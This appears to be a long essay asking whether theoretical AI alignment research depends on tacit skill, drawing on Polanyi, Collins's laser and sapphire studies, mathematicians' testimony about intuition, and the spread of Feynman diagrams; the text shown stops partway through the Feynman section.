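# Tacit skill in conceptual and mathematical AI alignment research

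## What tacit skill is and how to recognise it

Tacit skill is the part of an ability that people use without having put it into words, and perhaps without being able to. Glassblowers and surgeons have it, and their apprentices learn by working beside them because nobody expects a manual to be enough. Theoretical work looks different because a theorist's results are all on paper: the definitions, the proofs, and the arguments for choosing one definition over another. This raises the question of whether a reader can learn to do the work from the paper.

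The answer matters to AI alignment research, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Few people do the theoretical part. Anyone who wants more people to do it has to decide whether to write better textbooks or arrange apprenticeships, and that choice depends on what is holding newcomers back. People often assume that experimenters depend on tacit skill but theorists do not.

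### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a million, but usually cannot say how they do it.

Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A pianist attends to the music and has only a subsidiary awareness of the fingers that produce it. Pianists who focus on their fingers instead can become unable to play. On this account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person relies on such details to attend to something else and cannot say what the details are.

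Learning the particulars from a book does not help much. A cyclist who tips by an angle α at speed v stays up by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, so the curve must be wider at a higher speed or a smaller tilt. A beginner can memorise this formula and still fall off. Polanyi concluded more generally that explicit knowledge works only when somebody understands and applies it tacitly, and so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

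Teachers can teach cycling without being able to tell all they know about it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi argued that instructions leave a gap that pupils must bridge with their own intelligence, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not say. The same is true of intellectual skills. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside. Polanyi thought this applied to research too, and held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

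A tacit skill can be passed on in writing, provided the reader works through the record rather than just reading it. Polanyi wrote that chess players enter into a master's thought by repeating the games the master played. The score of a game lists the moves without the reasons for them, yet a student alone with a board can learn some of the skill from it, which fits badly with the usual picture of apprenticeship.

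### The TEA laser

The standard experimental case comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because a working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

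Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers Collins traced, four involved somebody moving for a longer stay. Twice, people tried to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Even after a visit, builders often failed and had to visit or telephone again. One British group made what looked to its members like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

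Some of the missing knowledge was mundane. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, which anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change of current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Other knowledge was missing because people withheld it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done the thing but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. Competing British laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

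Sometimes the experts were wrong about what mattered. For one model they supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found such precision impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely.

Collins sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain looking for builders who had worked in isolation, and found none, so he probably did not overlook many people who had built the laser from journal articles alone. But he thought the case unusually suitable for his thesis, and nobody in it had tested a really good manual. An American laboratory was just beginning such a test, using a later article that gave scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. Its members began by telephoning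 the authors, and Collins did not yet know how they had got on. In the 2021 interview he made a stronger claim, that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. The 1974 wording is safer because it counts telephone calls as contact and allows that somebody might reinvent the device.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that his early writings had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates them. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be described with enough effort, but it stays unwritten because its owners keep it secret or do not realise what the learner lacks. The position of the capacitor is an example. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires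 some of it, because the rider has to know how other road users will behave and what they expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle become explicit, but that collective knowledge could not, as far as anyone can foresee. He also concedes that much of what the laser builders had known tacitly was relational. As long as nobody writes relational knowledge down, it "looks and feels just like the other kinds", and the learner has to meet the person who has it. So the fact that learners needed a visit doesn't show that nobody could have written the knowledge down.

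The existence of collective tacit knowledge is disputed. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that the evidence for it shows only that people learn from dealing with one another, not that a group possesses knowledge. This changes little for a would-be apprentice, who on either account has reason to learn alongside other people.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, raises a more troublesome objection to Collins's whole scheme, which is that it classifies tasks and loses sight of what people know about them. Collins had remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, which makes that aspect of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". But building the robot would not change what a cyclist knows. Thornton finds the same problem in the laser study. Scientists who copied a short lead without noticing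 that its length mattered had a working laser, yet it is hard to name anyone who *knew* about the lead. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the study of theory, since a computer program that finds proofs does not show that mathematicians could have written down how they find theirs. Collins's categories are still useful as a list of obstacles to writing knowledge down.

### Alignment research, empirical and theoretical

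Collins meant the laser study to apply to theory as well. He argued that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules, and his example was school algebra. A pupil who solves an equation has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, that it may stand for something different in the next problem, and that a capital X is sometimes a different symbol. Nobody could list all such rules. The argument is sound, but it covers a skill that everyone who opens a mathematics paper has had since school. A newcomer needs to know whether a field's practitioners have some *further* tacit skill that its well-trained readers lack.

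Collins had no data on tacit skill in theorists. He chose to study experimenters because their know-how shows in their apparatus, and he admitted that he did not know how to observe the equivalent in theorists. Earlier surveys suggested that theorists were not aware of learning much outside formal channels, but Collins replied that people may not notice their most important sources. Historians have since studied theoretical cases directly, including the spread of Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method of calculation in particle physics.

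Alignment research can be experimental or theoretical. *Empirical* alignment researchers train, test or examine existing AI systems to learn how to make them safe. For example, they might deliberately give a language model a known fault and then measure how often a proposed test detects it. Much like the laser builders, they work with equipment that can fail for reasons no article mentions, and they can usually tell from a final measurement whether it worked.

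*Conceptual* alignment research tries to clarify what the alignment problem is and what a solution would need, mainly by argument and definition. One topic is what it would mean for a capable system to accept correction from its operators even when this interferes with its goals. The product is an essay or a proposed definition. No observable result shows that a definition is good, so other researchers have to judge it by thinking about it.

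The *mathematical* branch is called agent foundations, and studies what agents, goals and good reasoning are, to make alignment a well-defined problem. For instance, standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real reasoner does, so researchers have looked for sensible ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The result is often a theorem, and a competent reader can check each step of its proof. But judging whether the theorem has much to do with alignment is as hard as judging conceptual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, was for many years the main centre for agent foundations, and has left a record of its attempts to find and train people for it.

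### Four explanations of failure

If capable people read everything a group of theorists has published and still cannot do that kind of work, tacit skill is one possible explanation. There are at least three others, and more than one may hold at once.

If the skill is tacit, meaning that its holders cannot write it down, capable readers should fail even with the best account that willing practitioners can produce, but succeed after working beside them. Someone who can recite the field's results but has never done the work should be a poor teacher, as the intermediaries were in the laser study. Long practice on worked examples may also succeed where instructions fail, as it does in chess. Success after personal contact is not enough to favour this explanation, because experts also pass on in person what they could have written down but did not.

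That second possibility, knowledge that somebody could have written down but nobody did, is Collins's relational tacit knowledge. It is evidence for this explanation if strangers succeed once somebody codifies the skill, which means writing it down so that a reader can acquire it without personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a case that partly fits both explanations. A Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, go on for an extraordinarily long time, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could repeat the measurement. A group at Glasgow University managed it in June 1999, during a Moscow physicist's second working visit. Some of what the visitor taught them was easy to write down, such as hanging the crystal on a very short thread, using fine silk instead of steel wire, and saving the best vacuum for the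 final run. The right amount of grease on the thread was harder to specify. A Glasgow physicist judged it by the look of the band it left on the crystal, and could only say that there was a feel for it.

The visitor's patience was an intermediate case. The Glasgow physicists had tended to believe a reading that held steady for a morning, while the visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days. Collins proposed that authors report how many runs a result took, which would convey part of this patience in writing.

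Practitioners' claims that their skill can't be described are weak evidence that it is tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that the line between tacit and explicit is ambiguous, and that people have exploited this ambiguity in labour conflicts and to defend their professional autonomy. A serious attempt to write the skill down provides better evidence.

Differences in ability may also come from talent, which a teacher cannot hand over in person or in print. Polanyi said that discovery may take "exceptional gifts". Talent is the likelier explanation if people with the same teaching and the same access end up far apart, and if those who do well stood out beforehand or learned from the literature alone. In the sapphire work, for example, the Moscow visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists learned this method,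 but some of them had skin too dry for it to work. A research group's record is not enough to separate talent from teaching, because a master who accepts only gifted apprentices will turn out good researchers even if the apprenticeship teaches them nothing. A fair test would compare the group's members with equally gifted people who never joined.

Finally, the field may have no settled content to pass on. Collins ran into this possibility in 1972, when he tried to repeat the laser study on physicists who were building gravitational wave detectors. He could not tell who had a working detector, because that was what the physicists were arguing about. A good detector was one that gave the right result, but nobody could say whether that meant detecting waves or detecting none. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism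 in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism behind the regress. The two ideas do conflict in practice, because nobody can say that a student lacks a skill until there is some agreement on what exercising it well would look like.

This last explanation is more plausible when accomplished practitioners, judging independently, disagree about which work is good, or when students of different teachers learn incompatible ideas of how to proceed. It is less plausible when the work can be checked without relying on the teacher's opinion. A proof, for example, lets others check whether a theorem is true, though not whether it is important. The verdict can also change with time, as it did when physicists eventually accepted a detection of gravitational waves in 2015.

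A student's feeling of having learned something is a poor guide to whether they have learned it. The Glasgow physicists came home from a week in Moscow in 1998 convinced that the Russian results were correct, although they had not seen a single high reading and kept failing to get one for months. They turned out to be right, but by then they had gained trust in some colleagues, which a student can gain just as easily in a field where there is nothing definite to learn.

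## What mathematicians say intuition does in their work

Many mathematicians who have written about how they find their results give much of the credit to intuition. If theorists have a tacit skill, these accounts are a natural place to look for it. But "intuition" covers several abilities, and some may be easier to write down than others.

### Four jobs

Mathematicians have to choose a problem before they can prove anything. In *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Stevens quote the logician Solomon Feferman on the hunches mathematicians have about which problems are worth working on, what results to expect and which methods are likely to work.

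Guessing a result is separate from proving it. Carl Friedrich Gauss computed a long table of prime numbers and noticed that they thin out in a regular way. He conjectured that there are about x/ln x primes below a large number x. For a million, the formula gives 72,382 and the true count is 78,498, and the proportional error shrinks as x grows. Gauss could not prove this, but Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin did in 1896, about a century later. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tells the story in Patel's interview *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. Tao adds that number theorists have come to treat the primes as if they had been chosen at random. The model is not rigorous, but it has matched what they have proved.

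Someone who has guessed the answer still has to find a proof. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, describes this as a search problem: each step permits so many moves that the number of possible sequences explodes. Henri Poincaré made a similar point in 1900, when he wrote that analysis offers many procedures and that intuition lets the mathematician see the goal from afar and choose between them.

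Mathematicians also talk of sensing that an argument is wrong before they can find the mistake. Tao's advice page *On requests for career advice* tells readers to be suspicious when a problem solves itself almost effortlessly, and to check whether the same method would also prove a stronger statement known to be false. If it would, the method has a flaw. Anyone can follow this written test, though the suspicion that prompts it may be tacit.

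The evidence that mathematicians are good at sensing errors is mixed. Riehl, in *Formalizing post-rigorous mathematics*, recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky and a co-author attempted to prove a conjecture in topology. In 1998 another mathematician published a result that contradicted the proof's last corollary, but nobody identified the mistake, and Voevodsky stayed sure of the proof until the autumn of 2013. In an experiment described in Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says?*, 109 mathematicians judged a short proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, a standard fact of elementary calculus. Eighty judged the proof invalid and 29 judged it valid. Some of the 29 may have read too fast or thought the gaps easy to fill. Even so, a dependable sense for error should have produced more agreement on material this simple.

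The four jobs also differ in how soon a mathematician learns of a mistake. A proof eventually confirms a good guess, and a bad route comes to a dead end, but no theorem can show whether a problem was worth choosing. Tao thinks AI is already pretty good at supplying and verifying proofs, and that the difficulty comes when people have to evaluate and explain them (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). In the interview with Patel, he said he would like a formal language for strategies and for the plausibility of conjectures, like the one that exists for proofs, but called this more of a wish than a plan.

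### Poincaré and Hadamard on sudden ideas

In the best-known account, the 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré argued that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but most are of no interest. To create is to make the few useful ones, so "invention is discernment, choice". In his view, this takes a special intuition. Some people lack it but can still follow mathematics and even apply it, while others have it in varying degrees.

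Poincaré's chief example concerned Fuchsian functions, which he had defined using certain transformations. He had left this work for an excursion and was stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances when it occurred to him that the transformations were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. In the passage The Marginalian (2013) reprints, he says he felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and verified the result after he got home to Caen.

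Poincaré concluded from such episodes that an unconscious process tries out combinations and lets through only the promising ones. In another passage, which The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he says that the sterile combinations never enter the inventor's mind. But he could not observe any combinations being rejected. Perhaps there were none, and a well-stocked memory simply led him from one structure to a similar one. The episode is good evidence that he did not know where the idea came from, but much weaker evidence about its actual source. The idea itself was explicit, since it fits in a sentence and he could check it at his desk.

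Hadamard, who had helped to prove Gauss's conjecture, later studied such experiences in *Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), which treats mathematical invention as one case of invention in general. MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* summarises the process as preparation, followed by incubation, illumination and verification. Hadamard also recalled such an experience of his own. When a noise woke him abruptly, a solution he had long searched for appeared at once, in a quite different direction from any he had tried.

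Before Hadamard asked other mathematicians how they worked, the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* had published a questionnaire on the subject, with just over thirty questions drawn up with the help of two Geneva psychologists. According to Liljedahl, Hadamard complained that it did not ask about failures, and he thought that only first-rate men would dare to speak of theirs. He therefore revised the questions and put them to eminent friends, including Albert Einstein. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, say instead that he surveyed well beyond the famous names. They report that his main finding was that mathematicians often think in visual or even bodily terms, and that many do not think directly in words or symbols.

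If mathematical thinking does not start as words, a written proof is a translation of it. But such thoughts may still go into words fairly well, as Poincaré's did. To get candid accounts, Hadamard relied on people who had succeeded, since they can more easily admit their failures. This created a selection problem, because they cannot say how often equally strong hunches failed for less successful colleagues.

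Sudden illumination may not be typical in mathematics. Tao writes in *On requests for career advice* that "Eureka!" moments are remarkably rare in the field and that he does not have them. He says that patient work, directed by experience and intuition, solves most problems.

### Seven ways to think about a derivative

The topologist William Thurston gave a more concrete account of what mathematicians carry in their heads. The derivative of a function measures how fast the function changes. Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), listed seven ways of thinking about it:

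1. Infinitesimal: the ratio of an infinitely small change in the function's value to the infinitely small change in its input.
2. Symbolic: a set of rules, such as that the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹.
3. Logical: the number d such that, for every ε, the ratio of the two changes is within ε of d whenever the change in the input is small enough.
4. Geometric: the slope of the tangent to the graph.
5. Rate: the speed at an instant, if the input is time.
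6. Approximation: the best linear approximation to the function near a point.
7. Microscopic: what one sees on looking at the graph under stronger and stronger microscopes.

Thurston insisted that his list gives different ways of thinking about the derivative, not different logical definitions. He wrote that the differences start to disappear when these ways of thinking are translated into formal language, unless the writer works hard to keep the flavour of the original insight. The list could continue indefinitely. Entry 37 describes the derivative using Lagrangian sections and flat connections, a mental image that may be clear to one person but intimidating to another.

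One of these pictures, the derivative as the best linear approximation, helps in estimating √50 without a calculator. The symbolic rule, with n = ½, gives the derivative of √x as 1/(2√x), but it doesn't show which x to choose or how to use the result to estimate a root. A person who thinks of the derivative as a linear approximation looks for a nearby number whose root is easy, such as 49, and follows a straight line from there. At x = 49 the root is 7 and the derivative is 1/14, so moving one unit to the right raises the line by 1/14. This gives √50 ≈ 7 + 1/14 ≈ 7.0714, close to the true value of 7.0711.

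The picture also shows that the estimate must be too high, since the graph of √x bends downwards and its tangent lies above it. The error grows faster than the step. For √51, the line gives 7.1429 against a true value of 7.1414, about four times the error for twice the step.

Yet the logical definition contains every mathematical fact in the picture. If the ratio of the changes is within ε of d, then multiplying by the size of the step shows that the line's error is less than ε times that size. The "best" line is the one whose error becomes a vanishing fraction of the step as the step shrinks, and only one slope achieves this. Two people can know the same theorem even though only one of them thinks of 49.

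All of this can be written down without difficulty, as it is in calculus textbooks, but learning to use it readily takes longer. Thurston remembered spending a good deal of time and effort practising each way of thinking and reconciling it with the others. Similarly, the chess student in Polanyi's example has the master's moves on paper but still has to play them through.

Intuition felt tacit to Thurston too. He defined it as sensing something without knowing where it comes from, and said he put a lot of effort into "listening" to it because words and logic could get in the way. He also mentioned more practical obstacles. People are very good at taking in a scene but poor at turning an inner picture back into a drawing, so mathematicians publish fewer and worse figures than they have in their heads. Better tools help with this. Harriss and Stange report that AI-assisted coding has made computer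 visualisation far quicker and easier in the past year.

### Before, during and after rigour

Pictures can also mislead, and Tao's account of mathematical education, which Riehl quotes at length, is largely about how to handle them. In the *pre-rigorous* stage, which lasts until the early undergraduate years, students work from examples, fuzzy notions and hand-waving. In the *rigorous* stage, they learn to manipulate abstract objects precisely, without much attention to what the objects mean. In the *post-rigorous* stage, which usually begins late in graduate school, mathematicians are comfortable with the foundations of their field and can return to their early intuitions and refine them. Tao says rigour should destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition. Ideally, every heuristic argument suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa.

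A famous casualty of rigour was the belief that a continuous curve must have a tangent almost everywhere. A curve drawn without lifting the pen seems to have one at every point apart from a few corners, and it is hard to imagine how it could be otherwise. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no tangent at any point. One example of his type is

f(x) = cos(πx) + ½ cos(13πx) + ¼ cos(13²πx) + …

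Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the heights add up to no more than 2 and the sum converges to a continuous function. But each wave also oscillates thirteen times as fast, which makes it six and a half times as steep. In Thurston's microscopic picture, a curve with a tangent looks straighter as the magnification increases. This curve never straightens, because every increase brings finer and steeper waves into view. Steepness alone doesn't prove this, since the waves could cancel one another, but Weierstrass proved that they do not.

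The old belief came from a biased sample, the curves people could draw and the functions they had simple formulas for. Harriss and Stange list the counterexamples to it among the nineteenth-century surprises that challenged existing definitions and prepared the way for formal mathematics. Their more recent example is the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that looked disconnected in early computer images. Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved in 1982 that it is connected.

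Mathematicians kept relying on intuition after Weierstrass. An analyst who has worked through the explicit proof about his function has a better idea of what continuity permits. This suggests that post-rigorous intuition grows out of using the literature more than it serves as an alternative to it. Tao's stages also suggest why a newcomer can read everything in a field and still not contribute. The newcomer may be stuck in the second stage, able to check each line of a proof without seeing why anyone would write it.

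Tao also gives personal contact a role in *On requests for career advice*. He says a mathematician can solve a major problem after years of isolation, but only if they first talked to others and learned the necessary techniques, intuition and context. He does not say how much of that context someone could have written down.

### What seventy mathematicians told Leone Burton

Most of this testimony comes from eminent mathematicians. *Why is Intuition so Important to Mathematicians but Missing from Mathematics Education?* (1999) draws on a larger and more ordinary group. Leone Burton, a researcher in mathematics education, interviewed seventy research mathematicians. Each described how they had thought about a problem of their choosing, where and when they did so away from their desks, and how they knew they had reached an important point. Burton asked those who did not mention intuition why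 they hadn't, and asked those who described something like it whether they would call it intuition.

Of the seventy mathematicians, 83 per cent recognised something important that could be called intuition, insight or, less often, instinct. Prompting probably raised that figure. Fewer than five rejected the idea entirely, though Burton warned that this number was hard to state exactly, because someone who denied having intuitions might have had the same experience and called it something else.

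The mathematicians interviewed disagreed about what intuition is. Some described a flash, often on waking, while others described fitting small pieces together until the whole was right. Ten preferred the word "insight", and one of these called it a short cut that saves a lot of trial and error, but added that often you can't trust it. Another interviewee warned that intuitions can come close to prejudice. The women expressed doubts about trusting their own intuition more often than the men did, and some saw intuition in colleagues but not in themselves.

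The most useful answers are about where intuition comes from. A few of the mathematicians who recognised intuition thought that you either have it or you don't, and the rest attributed it to knowledge and experience. One interviewee rejected the word for this reason: "It is not intuition, because it comes from experience." Burton argued that if intuition comes from things people can learn, then teachers can cultivate it. That is a reasonable hope, but intuition may require talent as well as experience, and interviews with people who all became research mathematicians cannot separate the two.

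### Is intuition more than knowledge?

D'Alessandro, a philosopher, and Stevens, a researcher in mathematics education, argue that intuition is more than a large stock of facts, which a complete enough textbook would convey. They study *mature intuition*, which they define as the capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference about some subject. "Fluent" means that the inference takes little conscious effort, however much effort went into acquiring the capacity. "Reliable" rules out beginners' guesses, and "insightful" means that the results are often substantial truths and not just obvious ones reached quickly.

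D'Alessandro and Stevens argue against a view they call *epistemicism*, which holds that how well people understand a subject depends entirely on what they know and believe about it, and how confidently. They imagine Yann and Zev, who have taken the same calculus course and learned exactly the same facts, but only Yann can quickly see a promising way to attack an unfamiliar integral. D'Alessandro and Stevens conclude that Yann understands calculus better, although the two know the same things.

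Two imaginary AI systems, Alpha and Omega, form a more extreme pair. Alpha has no stored mathematical beliefs, but when someone asks it a question, it has a strong feeling about the answer, and that feeling is usually right. Omega knows every mathematical fact and every logical and explanatory relation between the facts, but finds none of them compelling. According to the paper, Alpha has some understanding, and Omega's understanding is incomplete.

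An epistemicist could reply that Yann must know more, since people can believe things they are not currently thinking about. D'Alessandro and Stevens answer that being ready to *form* a belief is different from already having it. Before he looks at the integral, Yann has no view about how to solve it. This seems right, but he does know *how* to find a method, and an opponent who counts knowing how as knowledge can accept everything in the story. The argument then shows that Yann has something besides a list of facts, which is what matters for tacit skill, but it doesn't show that nobody could write it down, for instance as a set of worked integrals with comments on what to look for.

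D'Alessandro and Stevens use the chess player Magnus Carlsen to show that the difference matters in practice. Observers credit him with finding good moves without much calculation. One estimate gave him 18 years of practice, compared with 26 and 33 for two of his rivals, and he reportedly studied less than other top players. D'Alessandro and Stevens infer that his advantage lies in better intuition, not more knowledge. However, years of practice are only a rough measure of knowledge, and if Carlsen did get further on less training, that suggests talent. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion whom they quote, spoke of "an incredible innate sense". An innate gift would help their case against epistemicism, but it is hard to square with their other main claim, that people can learn intuition.

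Avigad offers a rival, less mysterious account, in which understanding something means having certain abilities, such as recognising that a statement about numbers is an instance of a general result in algebra. A philosopher can describe these abilities one by one without knowing how a brain or a computer produces them. Avigad admits that two decades ago he did not see how to say anything substantial about intuition and insight, so he worked on more straightforward parts of reasoning. Machine learning has since given him a way to discuss them. A neural network trained on mathematical writing can suggest promising strategies, although the rules it relies on are spread across its parameters and nobody can state them.

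The literature evidently contains enough for some kind of learner to pick up a sense of direction from it without an apprenticeship. But that learner has to process far more text than any student could read, and the sense it acquires is no more explicit than a mathematician's.

### Can people learn it?

D'Alessandro and Stevens offer four suggestions for teaching intuition, drawn mostly from earlier work in mathematics education. Learners should build mental images they can manipulate. They should connect each concept with many examples and neighbouring ideas, because a definition alone gives them little basis for intuition. They should apply each concept to unfamiliar cases until their picture of it is general. They also need enough confidence to follow a hunch without questioning every step. To balance this confidence, the paper borrows the idea of an "alarm device", a habit of noticing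 when one is about to make a kind of inference that has gone wrong before.

The example is Alexandria, a trainee teacher and one of four students who were each interviewed several times. Alexandria was good at picturing how surface area changes as a shape grows. Asked about a spherical cap that grows from a point into a hemisphere, Alexandria saw the surface bulge outwards and concluded that equal increases in height add more and more area. In fact, each adds the same amount. On a sphere of radius R, a thin band at distance r from the axis has circumference 2πr. If the band is h high, its width along the sloping surface is hR/r. Multiplying the two cancels the r, so the area is 2πRh wherever the band lies. Bands nearer the top have a smaller circumference, but their gentler slope makes them wide enough to compensate exactly.

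In later sessions Alexandria reasoned from the structure of the formula, asking which quantities vary and which stay fixed, and the quick judgements became more reliable. This is encouraging, but it comes from one student in four interviews of an hour or two each, which were meant to find out how students reason, not to test a way of teaching. The authors report that no validated instrument for measuring intuition exists, and they know of no empirical support for the suggestion about unfamiliar cases.

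Training does not remove all the risk from expert intuition. The physicist George Green reasoned that an important function exists, but some regions have no such function. Oliver Kellogg, whose 1929 textbook the paper quotes, saw the danger of intuition in this case but also its value, because the same reasoning had led Green to a series of sound discoveries.

### How far to trust the testimony

Almost all of this evidence is retrospective. Mathematicians remember hunches that worked, such as Poincaré's on the omnibus, and have less reason to remember those that failed. A fairer test would have them record their hunches before checking them, then count how many turned out right.

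Hanna and Larvor point out that Thurston wrote his essay as a defence, though educators and philosophers often quote it as a disinterested description of mathematical life. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had accused him of claiming credit for results about three-dimensional spaces without publishing full proofs. Thurston replied that a community has to share an understanding before it can check a proof. His list of ways to think about the derivative is no less accurate for this, but it is a reason to be careful with his larger claims about how mathematics in general works. Other distinguished mathematicians disagreed so strongly with his confidence in human checking that they turned to machine-checked proofs.

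Mathematicians' taste may vary more than their testimony suggests. In an experiment that Hanna and Larvor review, 112 mathematicians rated a short proof from a collection chosen for beauty. They split into three groups with quite different opinions, and a majority rated the proof's aesthetic quality below the midpoint. Neither field nor career stage explained the split. When the study was repeated, pure mathematicians who knew which book the proof came from rated it more beautiful than those who did not. Some of what a student learns from a supervisor as good taste could therefore be local opinion. However, the mathematicians were not asked to judge which problems were worth working on, which is different from judging beauty.

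Many mathematicians, famous and otherwise, report relying on judgements they cannot give reasons for, and there are enough of these reports that it would be unreasonable to doubt that this happens. It is less clear whether they could give reasons if they tried, because few seem to have done so. None of Burton's interviewees talked about working on their intuitions to make them more frequent or more reliable. One said, "I don't think about it, I am just curious and I do it." Thurston thought that mathematicians should put far more effort into communicating their ways of thinking, which suggests he believed this was possible.

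Some writers have tried to teach mathematical intuition in print. Tao's advice page lists questions to ask about any standard lemma, such as why it needs each of its hypotheses, what kinds of problem it cannot help with, and when not to use it. The LessWrong post *a tale of two rigours* criticizes research training for usually pairing students with mentors and hoping they absorb something. It names two books that try to do better, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*. Knuth wrote his partly to teach the mental habits of research. Without an accepted way to measure intuition, it is hard to tell how much of it readers of either book have acquired.

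## How theoretical methods pass from person to person

Historians can count the people who use a method, even though they can't count intuitions. Because these people publish, historians can find out when each of them began using the method and whom they had met by then. Two cases are well documented. In one, physicists adopted a way of calculating whose rules were in print almost from the start. In the other, Thurston wrote about two branches of geometry in different styles, and mathematicians left one branch while many moved into the other.

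### What a Feynman diagram does

In quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces, electrons repel one another by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They can exchange one or more photons, and to calculate the probability of an outcome, a physicist has to add up a contribution for each possibility. Physicists knew this in the 1930s but could hardly do the calculations. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, the historian of science David Kaiser mentions a student of Werner Heisenberg's who went one step beyond the simplest approximation and had to keep track of hundreds of terms. A single contribution could run to four or five lines of algebra and was easy to leave out.

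Richard Feynman's diagrams, which date from the late 1940s, are a kind of bookkeeping. Suppose an electromagnetic field deflects a passing electron. To find the probability of this, a physicist takes four steps:

1. Draw every distinct way in which it could happen. A straight line stands for an electron and a wavy line for a photon. They meet at a *vertex*, where the electron emits or absorbs the photon.
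2. Turn each part of the drawing into a factor. A vertex becomes eD, where e is the electron's charge and D is a standard expression. Particles that exist only briefly within the process are called virtual. A virtual electron that travels from x to y becomes B(x,y), and a virtual photon becomes C(x,y).
3. Multiply the factors, and integrate over all the points where virtual particles could have appeared or disappeared.
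4. Add the results for all the drawings. The sum is a complex number, and the square of its size gives the probability.

In the simplest drawing, the electron meets one photon from the field at a single vertex, which contributes eD. In the next simplest, the electron emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0 and reabsorbs its own photon at point 2. Reading off the parts gives

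e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The extra photon adds two vertices and therefore a factor of e², which is about 1/137, so this correction is small. The next round adds another factor of 1/137, but it takes seven drawings. A physicist stops when the remaining terms are too small to matter.

Many of the integrals are infinite, because a virtual photon can have any amount of energy as long as it exists for a short enough time. Feynman wrote down the integrals from the diagrams and then altered them one at a time to remove the infinities, a step physicists call renormalisation.

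None of this seems to need an apprenticeship. A patient reader who has the rules and knows quantum theory well ought to manage.

### From the Pocono Manor Inn to Princeton

Feynman first presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania. The talk went badly. He spoke late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked in exasperation what rules governed the drawings.

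Personal contact with Feynman, who invented the method, did not help others much at first. Hans Bethe, his senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the theory, repeatedly asked him for coaching. Robert Marshak of Rochester, who had been at the meeting, had to ask Feynman to do the calculations for him.

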